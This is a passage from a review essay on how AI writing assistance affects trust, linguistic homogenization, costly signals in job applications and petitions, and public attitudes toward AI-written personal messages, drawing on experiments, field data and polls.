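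When the researchers contacted participants again almost three months later, they found no lasting effect. One short chat with a stranger is a weak intervention, so we can't infer from this result what months of assisted conversation would do.

Later work has mostly extended the idea rather than repeated the experiment. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) describes a 2025 test by Behrendt and colleagues on adhocracy+, an online platform for public participation. A tool that recommended comments to users increased participation and made the discussion seem better to them, without reducing their sense of autonomy. That tool chose what people read instead of rewriting what they sent. The review by Vannoy and colleagues describes a closer parallel, a randomized trial with people who offered emotional support online. AI suggestions made their replies more empathic, especially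 among those who had found empathy difficult at first.

### Trust games

In a trust game, players can lose money by trusting the wrong person, which isn't a risk when they only rate someone after a chat. *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* (Purcell, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which player A starts with 10 points, each worth 10 cents. Player B writes a short message to win A's trust, and A then decides how many points to send to B. The researchers triple whatever A sends, and B decides how much to return. If A sends all 10 points and B returns half of the resulting 30, each ends up with $1.50, but if B returns nothing, A loses the whole dollar.

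Half of the writers had an assistant based on GPT-3.5, which suggested how to continue whenever they paused for about a second and a half. They could accept a suggestion by pressing one key or type over it. A total of 1,637 Americans took part in two experiments.

In the first study, 602 people each read a message by one of 94 writers. The researchers told one group of readers that the writer could use AI to help draft the message, a second group that the writer could not, and a third that the writer might have used AI. The three groups did not differ significantly in how many points they sent, how much they said they trusted the writer, or how competent, benevolent and honest the writer seemed.

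The evidence that the conditions made no difference is stronger for stated trust than for money. The trust ratings were 37 times as likely if the conditions had no effect as if they had one, while the points results were only 4 times as likely. The test on points also came fairly close to significance (p = 0.068), so this experiment alone doesn't rule out a modest effect on behaviour.

In the second experiment, 493 people each read eight messages from a new group of 448 writers, half of whom had the assistant. Some readers saw a label on each message showing whether the writer had AI, and others saw none. Readers sent slightly more points to people who had written alone, but AI use accounted for only about 1% of the variation in points (p = 0.023). AI use made no difference to stated trust. Labels didn't matter either, whether or not the writers expected them.

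This was a demanding test because readers with labels saw AI-assisted and unaided messages side by side, the condition in which Airbnb guests had penalized AI-written profiles. Yet the small disadvantage for AI-assisted messages was no larger with labels than without them, so it probably came from the wording of the messages. AI-assisted messages were longer and warmer, but they scored lower on a computer measure of authenticity and contained fewer numbers. In a game about dividing points, a number may be part of a concrete promise, such as returning 15 of the 30, though Purcell and colleagues did not test whether that explains the difference.

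Messages with a larger share of AI-generated words also earned fewer points, though this was statistically significant only in the second experiment. Most writers accepted either very little AI text or almost all of it, so the data can't show the effect of moderate use.

The clearest benefit of AI was that it saved time. Purcell and colleagues divided the trust each message earned by the time its author spent writing it. In the second experiment, AI users scored much higher on this measure whether or not their AI use was disclosed. In the first, their advantage was significant only without disclosure. Because the measure rises whenever someone writes faster and earns roughly the same trust, a higher score doesn't mean that AI made anyone more trusted. For Ruth, saving time might be a drawback if Daniel values the time she spends writing.

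### Why these results differ from the vignettes

In imagined situations, people who learn that AI wrote a personal message think much less of the sender, as Molnar and others have found. In the trust games, players sent about as many points to AI users as to non-users, and also rated them about as trustworthy and benevolent. Because these ratings matched the players' behaviour, the games don't give much support to the idea that people say they dislike AI use but don't act on it. The difference between the two sets of results probably has more to do with the kind of message and relationship than with whether researchers measure what people say or what they do with money.

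Players in a trust game send messages asking for money. Generous and selfish players both have a reason to promise a fair return, so a promise is not strong evidence of character even without AI, and AI help can do little to weaken it. An apology to a friend is different because people expect it to show remorse and care. Purcell and colleagues make a similar distinction between cognitive trust, which rests on reasons to think someone reliable, and affective trust, which rests on an emotional bond. They tested only the first and warn that AI could affect the second.

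Strangers also owe each other very little, so a player who learns that an anonymous writer accepted some words suggested by AI has no reason to feel neglected. The two will never deal with each other again, and their conversation or game ends before either could notice a habit of relying on AI.

Purcell and colleagues were also less specific about how much AI wrote. They told readers that the writer could use AI to help draft the message, whereas many vignettes state that a chatbot wrote everything. Readers may also have been lenient because the experimenters, not the writer, had introduced the AI.

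Some vignettes produce small penalties for the same reasons. The fictional JT, for example, lost almost no trust by using AI to refine a work email, which is similar to the result in the trust games.

The stakes probably explain less. A dollar might lead readers to focus on whether the writer will repay them and ignore how the message was written, but it is too little to make anyone very careful. People also still care about AI involvement when they play for money. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) describes experiments in which more than 3,000 people played money games, including the trust game, with AI making some of the decisions. Knowing that AI was involved lowered their trust. An AI that decides how much money to return matters more to the other player than one that helps phrase a promise, because a person still decides whether to keep the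 promise.

*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) has since also used the trust game with opinion texts. The most helpful addition would be a version with personal messages, in which someone receives an AI-assisted apology and then decides whether to trust the sender with something valuable.

### Friends, couples and longer studies

No published experiment seems to have given an AI writing assistant to one person in existing friendships or couples and measured the other person's trust over several weeks. Most of what researchers know about real couples comes from interviews and public posts. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, for example, draws on online videos and articles about people's own relationships. People are more likely to post about a partner's use of ChatGPT if it upset or amused them, so this material can show what goes wrong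 but not how often.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, had 22 people text with two strangers for seven days without knowing that one was a language model. The model and the human partner followed the same instructions, but participants trusted the model more and sent it 70–80% of their messages. When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which. They had evidently noticed something distinctive but had not treated it as a reason for suspicion, which fits Zhu and Molnar's finding that people rarely think of AI unless something prompts them. The study is weaker evidence about AI-assisted messages between people, because no human sender was behind the AI's messages.

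Two other studies involve real correspondents, but both focus on the sender. Vannoy and colleagues describe a 10-day trial of Sunny, a chatbot that prompted people to send appreciative messages to their friends. Its users reported greater well-being and higher self-esteem than a control group, but the results don't show whether their friends felt closer to them. Sunny's prompts may have helped by reminding people to write at all, which is different from writing for them.

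Miura and colleagues tested ResQ, a program that turns an incoming email into a few questions and drafts a reply from the user's answers. Twelve people used it in a controlled experiment and eight in a field study with their everyday email. Users felt less control over what they wrote. In interviews from the field study, users thought they were communicating more often and better, which suggests they felt closer to their correspondents, although the researchers had expected them to feel more distant. Because the field study had only eight users and involved formal email, it is weak evidence of what might happen between friends.

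People in close relationships also use AI to decide what to say before they write anything. The 26 people interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* (2026) liked using it to analyse difficult situations, and said it was calming and helped keep arguments from escalating. Their partners did not take part in the study and might have disagreed.

There is little research even on chatbots designed for couples. *Design Framework for Conversational Agent in Couple relationships* (Jung and Park, 2025) found many studies of chatbots for individuals' mental health, but only limited systematic work on couples in difficulty.

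*ASIDE* (2026) is a rare study with both partners present. Ten couples revisited a text argument from more than a week earlier. An AI system inferred what each person had been thinking and feeling, and each partner corrected its guesses about themselves before the two compared accounts. Thirteen of the 20 participants had already used AI tools after conflicts. The study doesn't test AI-written messages, but an experiment that did could recruit couples the same way. Couples could agree that one of them, chosen at random, might have a writing assistant for a month, and both could report each week how much they trusted the other.

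## Whether language is converging and written signals are losing value

AI help could also have effects that no single pair of friends would notice. If thousands of people ask similar assistants to write their apologies, the apologies may become more alike, even if each is better than its sender could have written alone. Researchers call this loss of variety homogenization. They have also studied whether readers can still learn much about a writer from good writing once anyone can produce it.

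### How to measure convergence

Suppose Ruth texts Daniel "Sorry about the fish", and her colleague Omar, who is running late, texts a friend "Sorry, I'm hopeless today". An assistant rewrites these as "Sorry for the inconvenience" and "Sorry for the delay". Cosine similarity is one way to measure the change. Each text becomes a list of numbers, and the similarity of texts $a$ and $b$ is

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_k a_k b_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k b_k^2}}$$

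In the simplest version, the list has a 1 for each word the message contains and a 0 for each word it doesn't. The original messages have four words each and share one, so their similarity is 1/4, or 0.25. The rewritten ones share three words and score 0.75. Researchers usually generate the lists with a language model, which gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings.

Vocabulary can also shrink. The type-token ratio is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The two original messages combined have a ratio of 7/8, or 0.88, and the rewritten ones 5/8, or 0.63. But each message alone has a ratio of 1 both before and after rewriting, because none of them repeats a word. AI can therefore make people's messages more alike without making any one message more repetitive, and a study that measures vocabulary only within individual texts would miss this.

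Researchers also use classifiers, which are programs trained to predict something about an author, such as their native language, from their writing. For example, someone who knows that Ruth mentions details and Omar criticizes himself could match the original messages to their writers, but would have to guess with the rewritten ones. If a classifier becomes less accurate, people's writing reveals less about them.

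### Experiments with suggestions and light editing

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) used all three measures. The researchers asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English: pieces about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Just over half of the participants had autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o. In that group, the suggestions supplied about half of the Indians' text and 42% of the Americans'.

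With AI suggestions, the average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 to 0.54. The Indians moved closer to the Americans' unaided style than the Americans did to theirs. The significance tests overstate how certain these results are because they treat every pair of texts as a separate observation, although each text belongs to dozens of pairs. A classifier that guessed the writer's country was right 90.6% of the time without AI and 83.5% with it. For the email, which gave people little reason to name dishes or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. That is only slightly better than always guessing "Indian", which would have been right for 55% of the AI users, though 65 emails are too few for a precise figure.

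Correcting the Indians' grammar can't explain the convergence, because errors fell by similar amounts in both groups. The Indians' vocabulary became more varied with AI, rising to the American level. The content changed too. People who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while those with AI wrote more about family gatherings and happiness.

AI can also change the opinion a text expresses. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them a chatbot. About half of the 55 had it write much of the essay. Their essays were 69% more likely to take a neutral position than those of people without a chatbot. These heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were just as satisfied with them. The researchers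 randomly assigned who had the chatbot, but participants chose how much to use it. People without a firm opinion may be more willing to let a chatbot write for them, so the chatbot may not have caused all of the extra neutrality.

To study lighter help, Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT, and revised after feedback from an expert. The researchers gave three language models the same drafts and feedback, and asked for a general revision, minimal edits, or only corrected grammar. The students' revisions were small and took the essays in different directions, while the models made larger changes that moved the essays in the same direction, even when asked for minimal edits. When asked for minimal edits, the models removed 31–56% of pronouns and increased adjectives by 40–87%, whereas students typically changed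 the frequency of each part of speech by less than 5%.

One student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. An edit meant to correct only grammar reversed the first claim, saying that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and dropped "perhaps" from the conclusion that America was not ready. The study used small models, and stronger ones may follow such instructions better. Still, if Ruth asks for a grammar check on a message suggesting that she and Daniel should perhaps see less of each other, she should make sure the edit kept "perhaps".

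### Published writing and recorded speech

Outside experiments, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 880,000 texts. The researchers tracked changes since 2018 in Reddit stories, local news articles and abstracts of computer science papers, which made up most of the texts. For each month, they calculated the variance of a writing-complexity score. The variance is high when some people write simply and others elaborately.

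Variance fell in all three kinds of writing after ChatGPT's release. On Reddit, it had shown no clear trend before the release. In the abstracts, it was already falling, and it then fell almost three times as fast. In local news, it dropped sharply as soon as ChatGPT came out, which is suspicious because few newsrooms could have adopted ChatGPT that quickly.

The researchers also tested whether the share of text that a detector attributed to AI predicted later changes in variance. It did for Reddit and the abstracts, but not for the news. The Reddit result is fragile because the researchers looked back 20 months, and the data covered only 24 months after ChatGPT's release.

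In a more controlled test, Sourati and colleagues had three language models polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. The polishing usually cut the variance in complexity by a fifth to a half. With other texts, whose writers had answered questionnaires, polishing made it harder for classifiers to guess the writer's age, gender, politics and personality, though they still did better than chance. After polishing, the classifiers more often mistook writers for older people, men, Democrats and people low in empathy. The empathy result seems the most relevant to personal messages, but it describes only a program's guesses, and human recipients in experiments by Yin, Jia and Wakslak felt more heard by AI-generated replies.

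Sourati and colleagues found that polishing preserved a text's content. They compared each text with its polished version, and 87% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.95. This seems to contradict Abdulhai and colleagues, but an essay whose conclusion changes can still score highly if it keeps its topic and most of its arguments.

People may also pick up words that AI often uses and say them without its help. Yakura and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, tracked one such word, "delve", in podcasts and in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube. To estimate how common it would have been without ChatGPT, they built a synthetic control, a weighted combination of other words that had followed a similar trend before ChatGPT's release. After the release, "delve" became more common than this estimate in both the podcasts and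 the talks, and "comprehend", "boast" and "swift" also became more common in the talks. The podcasts are better evidence that people have picked up words from AI, because someone giving a talk may be reading a script that ChatGPT helped to write.

This kind of convergence can reverse. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) found that words typical of AI peaked around 2024 in papers from CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction, and then became rarer. It also cites earlier research in which several such words declined once people recognized them as signs of AI. Writers may now avoid "delve" so that their text doesn't look AI-generated, which is also why some leave typos in.

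### Whether AI caused the change

Writing was becoming more uniform before chatbots existed. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, tested how well classifiers could guess researchers' native language, or L1, from their paper abstracts. They used 1,200 English abstracts by writers from eight groups, including Japanese, German, and American and British English speakers, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The table gives the accuracy of two classifiers, each based on a different language model.

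| Abstracts published | Classifier based on Qwen3 | Classifier based on Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2015 | 72.8% | 71.8% |
| 2016–2022 | 65.0% | 62.8% |
| 2023–2025 | 63.3% | 59.0% |

The share of the decline that came before 2023 was 82% with one classifier and 70% with the other. Only this earlier drop was statistically significant. Utami and Sasano think better machine translation may explain it, since Google introduced a much more fluent system in 2016. They also mention other possibilities, such as changes in research topics.

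These results don't rule out an effect from chatbots. With 400 abstracts per period, the margin of error for the later drop is about 7 percentage points either way, so the true drop could be as large as the earlier one. The last period was also shorter, and many of its authors may not have used AI. When language models rewrote the oldest abstracts, the classifiers' scores fell further than they did between the first and last periods. Utami and Sasano treat this as an upper limit, because real authors don't have a chatbot rewrite every abstract.

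Even if writing became more uniform after ChatGPT's release, ChatGPT did not necessarily cause the change. Showing that it did requires a break from the earlier trend, or a comparison with similar writers who did not have AI. The Reddit stories and computer science abstracts do show a break. But in Kosch and colleagues' study of 14,262 conference papers from 1982 to 2026, phrases shared between papers became more common from 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and returned to their historical level in 2026. Comparing only 2020 with 2024 would have made AI look responsible. Vocabulary within the papers became more varied.

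The best causal evidence comes from the petition website Change.org. In 2023, it gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. Australian users got the tool 11 weeks later. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2026), by Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, compares changes in the first three countries with changes in Australia over those weeks. This comparison removes any trend that affected all four countries equally, including the use of ChatGPT.

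Access to the tool raised the average similarity between petitions from 0.240 to 0.296, an increase of 23%. Petitions also became about 50% longer and their vocabulary more varied, so, like Ruth's and Omar's apologies, they grew more alike without becoming more repetitive. The effect might be smaller where people use different chatbots in their own ways, because every user of this tool got drafts from the same model with the same hidden instructions.

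### A model of shared and personalized assistants

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, use mathematics to work out when assistants would make people write alike. Their model represents a person's style by how often they use certain features, such as particular words or sentence structures. Each time people write with AI, their style moves part of the way towards a mixture of the style they prefer and the assistant's style. The model leaves out other influences, such as friends and books. If everyone uses the same unchanging assistant, person $i$ eventually writes in the style

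$$p_i = (1-\lambda)r_i + \lambda q$$

Here $r_i$ is the person's preferred style, $q$ is the assistant's style, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how strongly people conform to the assistant. For example, suppose Ruth would like to open 90% of her messages with "Hey" and Omar 10%, while the assistant does so 30% of the time. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, Ruth ends up at 60% and Omar at 20%. The gap between them halves from 80 percentage points to 40, and it closes completely only if $\lambda$ is 1.

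Developers may also retrain an assistant on what its users write. In the model, this changes the style that everyone moves towards, but if people conform equally, the gap between Ruth and Omar stays at 40 points. Personalization makes more difference. Suppose each person has their own assistant, and a share $\rho$ of the writing it learns from is that person's own, with the rest coming from all users. The original gap then shrinks by a factor of

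$$\frac{1-\lambda}{1-\rho\lambda}$$

If two-thirds of the writing comes from the user, the gap is 60 points. If all of it does, the gap stays at 80 points and the assistant eventually leaves people's styles as they were. A personalized assistant that learns mostly from other people's writing would do little to preserve variety.

The model also explains why people might choose to conform more than is good for them as a group. It assumes that people gain from writing in a standard, easily understood style (with weight $b$), dislike departing from their own style ($c$) and like to sound different from others ($\theta$). If everyone has the same weights and $b$ is more than twice $\theta$, the level of conformity that people choose and the level that would be best for the group are

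$$\lambda_{\text{chosen}}=\frac{b-\theta}{b-\theta+c} \qquad \lambda_{\text{best}}=\frac{b-2\theta}{b-2\theta+c}$$

With $b=3$, $c=1$ and $\theta=1$, people move two-thirds of the way towards the assistant's style, although they would all be better off moving halfway. When Ruth decides how much to conform, she considers the loss of her own distinctiveness, but not that Omar now stands out less from her. Variety, measured by squared differences between writers, would be 2.25 times as high if everyone moved only halfway. If people don't care about sounding different ($\theta=0$), they move as far as is best for them all, and convergence is useful standardization.

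Thejaswi and colleagues did not fit these weights to data, so their model shows what could happen but not how likely it is. Its assumptions apply better to researchers whose reviewers reward polished English than to friends. Ruth, for example, may gain little from using standard English with Daniel, who already understands her.

Developers have started to build tools that remember a user's style. *PersonaMail* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an email assistant that lets users save and reuse their preferred tone and edits. The researchers built it after interviewing people who complained about problems such as always having to replace "I hope this message finds you well" with their own greeting. In a test with 16 people, its drafts scored 5.81 out of 7 for quality, compared with 4.31 for a standard chatbot. The test didn't measure whether different users' emails stayed different.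 Even if they did, when an assistant can write just like the sender, recipients can no longer take a familiar style as evidence that the sender wrote the message.

### Job applications and petitions as signals

Before chatbots, employers on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs, rewarded applications that were closely tailored to the job. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that for coding jobs, a one standard deviation increase in tailoring improved a worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less. Most bids were between $30 and $250. Tailored applications had generally taken more effort, and the workers who sent them were more likely to complete the job. Tailoring therefore worked as a costly signal, like the degree in Spence's theory.

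After chatbots spread, employers were willing to pay much less for tailored applications, and tailoring no longer predicted whether workers would complete the job. Among applications written with the website's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which applications contain no written signal at all. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often, and the least able fifth 14% more often, than in the market before chatbots. These are a model's predictions for an extreme case, not observed changes in hiring.

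*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines what employers did after the same website launched its AI tool in April 2023. It analyses more than 5 million applications for jobs involving internet marketing or PHP, a programming language. Workers whose earlier letters were the least tailored improved the most with the tool, which narrowed the differences between applicants. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks (when an employer starts a private conversation with an applicant) fell by 52%, and it fell even for letters written without the tool. This fits the costly-signal theory's prediction that people who do their own writing also lose, although some applicants who didn't use the tool may have used ChatGPT.

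Employers relied more on evidence that was harder to fake. The correlation between callbacks and workers' reputation scores, which summarize their past work on the website, rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, completed jobs or wages during the first five months. Employers may have partly made up for the lost signal, or they may have hired the same number of people but chosen less well. Galdin and Silbert's estimates give some reason to worry that they chose less well, because what employers could see about workers, including their reputation, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Relying on reputation also makes it harder for newcomers to get work.

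Most workers sent the AI's letters with little or no editing. When they spent longer than usual editing, they were more likely to get an offer. The extra editing may have improved the letters, or workers may have spent more time on letters for jobs that suited them.

On Change.org, better writing did not lead to more support. Independent raters scored petitions written with access to the AI writing tool nearly a standard deviation higher on writing quality and persuasiveness. The share of petitions that received a comment within 30 days fell by an estimated 2.5 percentage points, with a margin of error from a 6.4-point fall to a 1.3-point rise. The tool may therefore have had no effect on success, but a large benefit is unlikely. Before the tool arrived, well-written petitions were more likely to succeed. Afterwards, writing quality predicted success less well, and by some measures better-written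 petitions did worse.

Corpus and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. AI may have improved the wording but not the substance, readers may have suspected AI, or writers may have felt less attached to their petitions and promoted them less. The last would explain why quality stopped predicting success. Someone who spent an evening writing a good petition was probably willing to press friends to sign it, but someone who generated one in two minutes may not be.

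### How far this applies to private messages

Researchers seldom see private messages, so they study essays, papers, petitions and applications instead. The closest substitute here is the email in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, but that was a request to a boss and had to be at least 50 words long. Texts between friends are often shorter and full of private references. An assistant could remove much of what makes them distinctive, but friends have less reason to use one for a four-word text.

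AI use is probably less common in private messages too. Corpus and colleagues estimate that AI wrote over half of the petitions by people with access to the tool. In YouGov's February 2026 poll, only 13% of American adults had used a messaging app's AI to draft even one message in the previous month. Any convergence in private messages is therefore likely to be smaller so far. Researchers could measure it by asking volunteers to share messages from before and after they began using an assistant, along with messages from people who never used one. They would also need consent from the people the volunteers were messaging.

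People who receive personal messages usually can't compare them the way employers can compare applications. A job on Freelancer.com attracted about 51 bids on average, so an employer could see that many applications had become equally polished. Daniel gets one apology and can't tell that it resembles thousands of others. He is more likely to notice that Ruth no longer sounds like herself. A bereaved person who receives dozens of condolence messages in a week can more easily notice that they sound alike.

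Employers also learn from results. Tailored applications lost more value among employers who had recently hired someone in the same field, perhaps because they knew what applications used to look like. Friends rarely get such clear feedback, and Zhu and Molnar found that people seldom think of AI when they read an ordinary message. Friends may therefore keep taking a thoughtful apology as a sign of effort long after it has stopped being good evidence of it.

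If recipients do notice, they may look for other evidence, as employers did. Daniel could give less weight to how well Ruth apologizes and more to whether she turns up next week. That would be easier for old friends than for people who have just met online and may have only each other's messages to judge by.

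## Surveys and interviews on what people find acceptable

AI-written apologies may one day become as acceptable as printed cards, or people may go on objecting to AI in other people's messages while using it in their own. To find out, researchers have asked people what they do, what they think others do and what they approve of.

### What people expect of others

*Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations* (Purcell, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed representative samples of 477 people in the UK and 765 in the US about tools that alter text, voices or video, for example by making a message more persuasive. In the UK, every participant rated how acceptable it would be to use each tool "openly" and "secretly", and how likely they and others were to use it. In the US, the researchers randomly assigned each person to judge either open or secret use, and either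 their own use or other people's.

| Average rating | UK (1 to 5) | US (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability of open use | 3.41 | 56.9 |
| Acceptability of secret use | 2.72 | 53.6 |
| Likelihood of using the tools themselves | 2.80 | 40.4 |
| Likelihood that others would use them | 3.73 | 71.4 |

The UK participants clearly preferred open use to secret use. In the US, where no participant compared the two, the difference was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.067). People seem to care about secrecy when asked about it but may not think of it otherwise, much as Zhu and Molnar's participants did not think of AI until someone mentioned it.

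In both countries, people expected others to use the tools much more than they would themselves. If everyone in a representative sample predicted accurately, the two averages would match. The 31-point gap in the US means people overestimated others' use, understated their own, or took "others" to mean "at least some other people". Purcell and colleagues conclude that people overestimate others' use, though they acknowledge that some may have understated their own to protect their reputation.

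*Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) reports on the version since published in the *British Journal of Psychology*. It points out that participants could have been thinking of friends, colleagues or strangers. The data are also from 2021 and 2022, before many of today's tools became popular. Zhu and Molnar later asked participants to estimate use among Americans in general as a percentage, and found no overestimate. The average guess was slightly below the share of participants who had recently used a chatbot for messages.

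Purcell and colleagues also conclude that people expect others to use the tools less responsibly than they would themselves. They base this on how closely expected use followed approval in the US study. When people found a tool 10 points more acceptable, they rated themselves about 8 points more likely to use it, but rated others only about 3 points more likely. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a participant's own opinion is a better guide to what she will do than to what strangers with other opinions will do, even if she thinks they are responsible. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have had to ask participants what they thought other people found acceptable.

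### How a mistaken belief could change a norm

Purcell and colleagues warn that such beliefs could become self-fulfilling. They cite earlier research in which people's behavior, especially when it was morally questionable, depended on both what they thought others did and what they thought was acceptable.

Suppose that 20 out of 100 people use AI for apologies whatever anyone else does, 40 would use it if they thought at least half of people did, and 40 never would. If everyone knows that only 20 people use it, the number stays at 20. But if everyone wrongly believes that most people already use it, the middle 40 join in and the total rises to 60. The belief is then true, so an accurate poll would no longer persuade anyone to stop.

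What people do can also affect what they think is right. Participants in the US study rated other people's use of AI as slightly more acceptable than their own (57.6 against 52.9). Purcell and colleagues suggest that people may come to accept what they believe is common. Suspicion could also lead more people to use AI, since Ruth has less reason to write her own apologies if Daniel gives her less credit for them.

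None of this has been tested directly yet, because Purcell and colleagues questioned each person only once. Repeated polls give a mixed picture. YouGov's earlier poll, *AI Uses*, found that 20% of Americans had used AI to write an email to someone and 44% would not consider it. In April 2026, YouGov again found that 20% had done so, but the share who would not consider it had risen to 52%, which looks more like resistance than acceptance.

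Other answers moved in the opposite direction. In August 2025, according to YouGov's *Writing and AI* (2025), 60% of adults never used AI to help them write, and 8% of those who did had sent whole AI-written documents or messages without editing them. By April 2026, the figures were 54% and 14%. Each poll's margin of error is about 4 points, and larger for AI users alone, so some of these changes could be due to chance. If they are real, AI writing is becoming more common among people who don't mind it, while others are becoming more firmly opposed.

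### National polls on AI and relationships

Americans are pessimistic about what AI will do to relationships in general. In June 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) asked 5,023 adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in society" would affect people's ability to "form meaningful relationships with other people". Half said it would worsen this ability, 5% said it would improve it, 25% said it would do neither, and 20% were not sure.

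People who use chatbots are much less worried about their own relationships. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 2,605 of them whether using chatbots "helps or hurts" parts of their lives. For "your relationships with other people", 13% said it helps, 15% said it hurts and 72% said neither, while 61% thought chatbots made them more productive.

The two results are compatible. The first question covers all of society and every kind of AI, including chatbot companions, and most of the 72% may never have used a chatbot for anything to do with a friend. Users also can't easily notice some harms. If Daniel has started to doubt Ruth's messages but hasn't told her, she could honestly answer "neither".

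Using AI for advice about other people may be about as common as using it to write to them. In YouGov's April poll, 25% of adults had got "advice on a personal matter" from AI. Narrower questions give lower estimates. Pew found that 10% of adults use chatbots "for emotional support or advice". Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a May survey, found that 27% of adults use AI for social, emotional and personal purposes. Of these, 53% turn to it for advice on difficult situations, or about 14% of all adults.

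Few people avoid chatbots altogether because they fear disapproval. Only 14% of non-users told Pew that "I think others will judge me for using them" was at least a minor reason, while 83% cited a lack of interest. People also avoid AI for reasons unrelated to sincerity. Florida Politics' *How U.S. adults are using AI, according to AP-NORC polling* quotes a data scientist who stopped using ChatGPT for emails because of its environmental impact and the risk to her writing and thinking skills, though she still uses AI heavily for coding.

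### Guilt among senders

Danielle Hass, a consumer researcher at Kennesaw State University, and her colleagues ran the five experiments on guilt in which people imagined using AI for messages to loved ones. In TechRadar's *I write about AI for a living*, Hass says the guilt arises when the recipient expects real personal investment, as with birthday wishes, love letters, wedding vows and notes of appreciation. TechRadar contrasts these with shopping lists and work emails.

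In a November Associated Press story, carried by ABC News as *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (2026), Hass said people felt guilty mainly because they thought they were being dishonest. *The Emotional Cost of AI-Written Messages* (2026), from NYIT, the university of Hass's co-author Colleen Kirk, similarly traces the guilt to claiming credit for words one did not write. It treats brainstorming with AI as less of a problem than having AI write the whole message.

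If the guilt comes from dishonesty, disclosure should relieve it. But Claessens and colleagues found that disclosure doesn't remove the recipient's disapproval, so Ruth could feel better after telling Daniel about the chatbot, and he could still think less of her.

In Hass's experiments, earlier experience with AI did not reduce the guilt. This suggests that the guilt won't simply fade as people get used to AI, although participants may have used it for tasks other than writing heartfelt messages. Purcell and colleagues found that people who were more familiar with AI communication tools considered them more acceptable, but they asked about the tools in general, not about heartfelt messages.

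Imagined guilt may also differ from what people feel after sending a message that was well received. Some informal evidence suggests that people do feel guilty about real messages. The artist Olivia Tai has set up a "confession box" for AI secrets more than a dozen times in American cities. ABC News quotes notes from people who had used AI for a breakup text, for a letter to a girlfriend's grandmother on her 80th birthday, and for every text to a boyfriend. But people who felt fine about using AI for their messages had little reason to leave a note.

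### How people use AI before they press send

Many people turn to AI because they know what they feel but can't phrase it. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, which draws on 131 public posts, videos and articles, calls this work "articulation labor", the effort of putting a feeling into words a partner can take in. One person, for example, knew they were sorry but kept sounding defensive. The study distinguishes articulation from the work of having the feeling, which nobody can delegate. But the two are sometimes hard to separate. Another user could not tell whether they were angry or hurt until they had typed it out and ChatGPT had asked them a question. In such cases, AI may influence the feeling as well as the wording.

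Others use AI to calm down. Coco, a 25-year-old teacher interviewed for *From Content to Strategy*, had lost all her money in a scam, and her parents' reaction sounded to her like blame. A chatbot suggested that they were probably worried. She later explained her feelings to her parents, who were understanding, and she says she has told them more about her life since. The chatbot had only her side of the story and its guess happened to fit, but an equally confident wrong guess could have made things worse.

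The 26 interviewees typically asked AI to analyse a situation, then to suggest an approach or rehearse the conversation. They were happy to let AI write polite, error-free text to bosses and tutors, but with friends, partners and family they mostly wanted ideas, and wrote the messages themselves because they disliked the machine-like wording. Participants in Hass's experiments may therefore have felt guilty about letting AI write messages to people they are close to, which many users avoid doing.

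AI can also help people avoid a conversation. One interviewee said it helped her let go of conflicts and move on. That may be wise in a petty quarrel, but a few interviewees worried that AI's tendency to avoid conflict could hide deeper problems. In the study of romantic messages, partners complained about another kind of avoidance. One person objected that their partner consulted ChatGPT first in every argument, and another felt "ambushed with the thoughts and opinions of a robot".

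One couple used AI together during a recurring argument about chores. They turned on ChatGPT's voice mode and asked it to translate each side's position to the other. The woman said it helped because neither of them had to be "the bad guy". Both partners could hear what the AI said, so neither had to disclose using it.

About half of the interviewees thought AI had helped their relationships, and the rest saw little effect. Those who thought it had helped tended to use it less over time, partly because they felt they had learned to handle such situations themselves.

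### Who benefits, and at what cost

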